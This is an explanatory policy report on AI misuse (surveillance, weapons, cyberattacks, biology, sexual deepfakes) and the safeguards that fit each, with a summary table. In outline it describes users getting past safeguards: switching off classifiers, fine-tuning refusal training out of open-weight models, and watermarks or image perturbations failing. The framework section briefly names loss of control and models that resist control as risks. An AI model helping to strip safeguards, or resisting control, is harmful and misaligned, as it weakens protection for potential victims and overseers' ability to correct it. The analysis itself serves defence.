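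In its reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the test. GAO still got a feasible plan, even though more than 99% of the responses were acceptable by that count.

The two findings are compatible. If each response has a 0.92% chance of being unacceptable, and the chances are independent, a user who gets 325 responses has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Several acceptable responses can also be combined into something harmful. A developer that measures its safeguards one response at a time will therefore overestimate how well they work against someone who keeps trying.

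Brinsa adds that one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, although GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. By then the investigators already had the plans. Several refusals in a row on the same violent subject are much stronger evidence of harmful intent than one, and a developer could respond by immediately ending the session or passing it to a human reviewer. This would occasionally interrupt a novelist or a security planner, but that is a small harm compared with a bombing.

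Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through only one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same attempts defeat all three. O'Brien and colleagues added a method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material. This stopped filtered models from using dangerous passages supplied by the user, which filtering alone could not do, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that some developers are starting to estimate the risk that remains after all their safeguards, taking into account how those safeguards work together.

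Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that protection varies greatly between companies and between domains of misuse. A strong safeguard at one company may therefore only lead a determined person to use a competitor's model, as happened with the researchers who took their blocked virus questions to a more permissive model.

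## Safeguards outside the model, and which misuse each one fits

Even if every AI company refuses to help someone, that person can download an open-weight model and run it at home. The developer can't see the requests, has no account to suspend and can't take the model back. The user can also switch off any classifier that came with it. The remaining protection has to come from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or from outside the model.

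### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October. The gap may have narrowed since 2025 but may no longer be narrowing, and the two groups' figures are hard to compare because they used different tests.

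According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best models in general ability by an average of four months since January. The institute's test of visual and spatial reasoning uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind.

A model that trails by only a few months can still be far behind in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, which had just improved greatly. The gap matters to defenders because it gives them time to prepare. GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest practice network, came out in September 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model that can do the same will arrive between January and April 2027.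 These dates are only a rough guide, because AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

Open-weight models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

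### Safeguards that survive a download

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove from a downloaded model. Most safeguards are not tamper-resistant; a short period of further training can undo refusal training, for example. Developers of stronger methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of training examples. But when other teams attack these methods, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

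Filtering the training data has worked better. Maiwald and colleagues note that restoring what O'Brien's filter had removed took up to 10,000 training steps, though even that many steps require little computing. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information slowed recovery, and show that removing information can't by itself guarantee resistance to tampering.

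Also, only one person has to pay to remove a safeguard. If someone spends \$100 on it and 1,000 others download the result, that works out to ten cents per download. Thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards trained away are already circulating.

Developers could at least measure the risk before releasing a model's weights by trying to retrain it for harmful purposes. *Open Technical Problems* found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this. Because publishing the weights is irreversible, a developer can also first offer the model through its own service for a few months and study how people misuse it.

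### Marks that show how an image was made

One of the two main forms of provenance marking is a signed record. The camera or image generator computes a fingerprint of the file, adds a note of which tool made it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes the picture afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. But the record is only attached to the picture, so it is lost when a platform strips out metadata or somebody takes a screenshot.

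A hidden watermark is in the picture itself. The generator nudges many small features of the image in directions set by a secret key, and a detector counts how many point the right way. In an unmarked image about half will, by chance. If $k$ of $n$ features agree with the key, the detector can compute

$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2},$$

which measures how far the count is from chance. With 400 features, 240 agreements give a $z$ of 4, which an unmarked image would reach about once in 30,000 tries. Suppose heavy compression reduces the agreements to 212. Then $z$ is 1.2, which about one unmarked image in nine would reach, so the detector can no longer tell. (The numbers are invented.)

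Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code on marking agree to combine signed records with hidden watermarks, which is sensible because the two fail for different reasons. Anthropic signed the code and marks Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, 2026).

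The law makes an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to label them clearly (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The visible label matters because a friend who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only a detector can read (Ball, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, 2026).

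A mark is good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but its absence is only weak evidence that the picture is real. Suppose 20% of the pictures in a newsroom's inbox are AI-generated and 60% of those carry a mark that has survived. A picture without a mark still has about a 9% chance of being AI-generated. People trying to deceive will also avoid tools that mark their output, and users of open-weight models can often turn the marking off. Signed records are therefore more useful for proving that a photograph is genuine than for catching a forger. If a satellite company signed its images, editors could check the signature within minutes instead of waiting days for another satellite's picture.

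Marks do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, which don't need to fool anyone to do harm.

### Matching and removing abusive images

Platforms find known abuse images with perceptual fingerprints, which summarise how a picture looks instead of recording its exact data, so resizing the picture changes its fingerprint only slightly. Software compares each upload's fingerprint with those on a list from charities such as the IWF and treats any that are close enough as a match.

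How close is close enough? Suppose a fingerprint has 64 yes-or-no values and the software accepts up to ten differences. For two unrelated pictures with random values, the chance of a false match is

$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{64}{k} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

At that rate, about one harmless picture in 100 would match something on a list of a million fingerprints. Real systems therefore use longer fingerprints, and a person should check any match before anyone reports the uploader to the police.

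Matching stops a reported image from reappearing again and again, which is much of what victims suffer. It can't recognise an image that nobody has reported, so it doesn't stop someone from generating a new one. Adults can use the StopNCII service, which computes an image's fingerprint on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint, not the image, to participating platforms.

The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also placed a legal duty on platforms. According to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of advice from the Federal Trade Commission, a platform must remove such an image and its copies within 48 hours of a request, and victims can complain to the commission if it doesn't. The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in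 the first days after the duty took effect.

The act's 48-hour deadline is much shorter than the three weeks in which X removed nothing in the 2024 audit, and repeating that audit would show whether removal is faster in practice. The act still depends on the victim finding the image, and 48 hours is long enough for a whole school to see it. It covers only publishing and threatening to publish, so a man who makes a fake and keeps it on his own phone doesn't break it. Civil liberties groups object that the act gives people no way to contest a false complaint, which makes it safest for platforms to remove even lawful pictures.

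Criminal law can be used against people who make abuse images of children. The technology blog Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. A company can make such a report only when the image passes through its service.

### Bans on undressing tools

The newest laws target the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the ban to systems meant for this purpose, and to general systems that can foreseeably be made to do it and lack reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and a way to report abuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such images.

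The second part matters most, because it makes weak safeguards illegal in themselves. Under it, a company could no longer defend itself by blaming "bad actors" whose misuse it should have expected. But the regulation covers only images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and it expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. The ban would therefore not have covered the many Grok images from January that put women in bikinis. The CCDH's count of three million combines swimwear images with more explicit ones, so it is impossible to tell how many of them the ban would have covered.

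Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, so the power to take it off the market matters more than the fine.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified versions of them have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images of children. Under the EU ban, which later corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer distributed its model, and the developer isn't responsible for results that require significant technical modification. That is fair to developers, but it means the police and the websites that host the modified copies have to deal with them.

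Other governments have set different limits. Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime in Britain since February 2026, even if nobody else sees it. Minnesota banned technology that digitally undresses people, and in July xAI sued to block the law on free-speech grounds. Techdirt, though critical of such apps, argues that Minnesota's ban is far too broad. A narrow ban takes detailed drafting, as in the EU, where the exceptions include medical images and virtual fitting rooms.

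### Protecting where a photograph was taken

Misuse of AI to locate people from photographs requires different safeguards, because the photographs are usually genuine and lawful. Many platforms already remove GPS data from uploads, but that stops only the easiest way to find where a photo was taken.

Showing the picture to fewer people works better. The woman on the walking holiday could share it only with friends, who could still give it to a rescue team. She could also post it publicly after leaving the hut. A late post still reveals where she has been, which may be enough to find her if she goes there every summer, but nobody could use it to find her at the hut that evening. Neither precaution helps if a mutual friend passes the picture on.

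Taking care not to reveal one's location probably works best in writing. In Anthropic's test on tweets, most of the people whose homes models guessed closely had named a specific place. Leaving out such names would not have hidden everyone, but it removes the most common clue. Photographs are harder to clean because models can use many different clues in them.

Another idea is to adjust many pixels slightly, so that people barely notice the change but a model's internal description of the picture drifts towards another place. However, the pursuer chooses the model and can try several. If an alteration has a 70% chance of fooling any one model, independently of the others, it has only a 17% chance of fooling all of five. The pursuer can also wait for a newer model. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) found that similar alterations meant to protect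 faces failed against newer systems, and a person can't go back and alter a picture that others have already saved. The alterations also don't stop someone who knows the valley from recognising the church.

Privacy law mostly binds organisations. European data protection law would apply to a company that sold a service for locating strangers, but it exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover an individual searching from home. The AI Act forbids building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, but has no similar ban on databases for recognising places. Privacy International finds gaps in accountability that need urgent attention. Laws on data brokers, the companies that sell personal details, can reduce the information available to find. Since August 2026, brokers in California have had to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state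 website.

Stalking law is the most relevant law for the case of the man looking for his former partner. English law requires a course of conduct, so asking one question about one photograph isn't normally a crime, but it can become evidence later if the company kept a record. Many American states also let victims of abuse use a substitute address in public records, which protects them whichever model the pursuer uses.

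Guarding against state surveillance requires limits on the state. Anthropic argues that democracies should check whether their existing legal safeguards still hold now that analysts' labour is cheap. The obvious one to strengthen is the requirement for a warrant before searching a person's records. That requirement fails where nobody enforces it, as in Mali, where the consultant had it removed from the software.

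### Updates, logins and ordinary security

Among safeguards outside the model, those against computer attacks have the best evidence, because a repaired flaw stays repaired against every model. It is still unclear whether repairs can reach users quickly enough. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about \$1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's open code, which showed where the flaws were, before users received the updates.

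Telling people to install updates within hours can't help before an update exists, so software makers also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it in an update. After that, ordinary users mostly need automatic updates.

Organisations that can't patch quickly can still take old systems off the internet, keep sensitive systems on a separate part of the network, and require a second proof of identity at login. Booz Allen's test suggests that protecting logins would slow an AI attacker as it does a human one. These measures are routine and cheap, and they don't require knowing which model the attacker used.

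### Materials, parts and DNA orders

Physical controls also work whatever AI model someone has. For weapons, explosives are probably the best thing to control. European law has restricted sales of certain ingredients for explosives to the public since 2021 and requires shops to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Small motors, cameras and flight controllers are much harder to control because model-aircraft clubs and film crews buy them too.

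Export controls on missile parts can slow a state or an armed group, but the Yemeni engineers had already obtained enough hardware to test-fire a rocket. Anthropic says that learning whether models help people get around material constraints is a critical research task. Its case of the Russian buyer who asked for supplier lists suggests that they might. An AI purchasing agent that can write to suppliers nonstop poses a different threat from a better guidance program, and customs officers are better placed than a classifier to catch its purchases.

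Biology laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Careful companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial struggled with practical work even when they could use an AI model, so screening DNA orders is a sensible second obstacle.

Screening software needs updating as AI improves. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that it missed some dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs predicted most likely to work, though nobody made the proteins to check. Compliance is a bigger weakness. When researchers at MIT tested suppliers in 2023, 36 of 38 filled orders that good screening should have stopped.

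Voluntary screening by most suppliers also gives less protection than their market share suggests. If companies with 80% of the market screen well, they stop fewer than 80% of dangerous orders, because a buyer can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. A rule that covers every supplier, as well as the machines that make DNA in customers' own laboratories, would protect much more than better software at the companies that already screen well.

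### What the rules and company frameworks name

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Surveillance and conventional weapons are not on the list. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public safety and fundamental rights, so a company could add both, but the code leaves much of that judgement to the company.

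The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also set no threshold for locating people or guiding a drone. In these frameworks, each company sets out what it will test and what protections a dangerous result triggers. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covers mass-casualty weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, automated AI research, and models that resist control. Anthropic's May 2025 version set formal thresholds for mass-casualty weapons and automated AI research, and kept cybersecurity under review.

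The companies may still prohibit such uses. Anthropic's usage policy forbids both, and the company tested for them in 2026. But a usage policy only restricts what customers may do and, unlike a framework, can't delay a release. A model that became much better at finding strangers would not trigger a formal warning under any of these three documents.

Monitoring could close part of the gap. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that in July the EU's AI Office explained to companies how analysing real use can form part of their duties after release. Such analysis would reveal tracking and weapons work even when the code doesn't mention either, but only on services the developer runs. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes some of the most serious cases. In the United States, the White House's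 voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones.

### Which safeguard fits which misuse

The table splits image misuse into sexual deepfakes and forged documents because they call for different safeguards. The evidence column rates how well each safeguard has been shown to work, not how well the misuse has been documented.

| Misuse | Skill involved | Bottleneck that remains | Safeguard that fits best | Evidence for the safeguard | Main gap |
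| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating and watching people | Reading scenes, linking posts and accounts | Having pictures or posts to work from | Smaller audiences and fewer named places; warrants and stalking law | Weak: indirect support from tests, no trial of the precautions | Pictures already online, and single searches that look innocent |
| Weapons software | Code applied to movement and vision | Explosives, manufacturing and real test flights | Control of explosives and specialised parts | Weak to moderate: long experience, but no measured effect on AI-assisted projects | Ordinary drone parts, and states that make their own weapons |
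| Attacking computer systems | Code | Getting a first foothold and avoiding active defenders | Fast updates and protected logins, with early access for defenders | Fairly strong: confirmed repairs, though no count of attacks prevented | Projects with too few people to fix flaws, and old systems nobody updates |
| Dangerous laboratory work | Scientific knowledge, interpreting results | Practical skill and materials | DNA-order screening, with classifiers on the model | Moderate: tests of both, but none against a real attacker | Suppliers that don't screen, and experts who need little help |
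| Sexual images without consent | Image editing | Almost none beyond one photograph | Refusals and output checks by the service, backed by bans and takedown duties | Moderate: such images became much rarer on X after it restricted Grok | Open-weight models that people run in private |
| Forged documents and false news pictures | Image generation and editing | Convincing somebody who can check | Independent records, with signed originals where they exist | Weak: individual cases, no systematic count | Unmarked fakes, and events with no second source |
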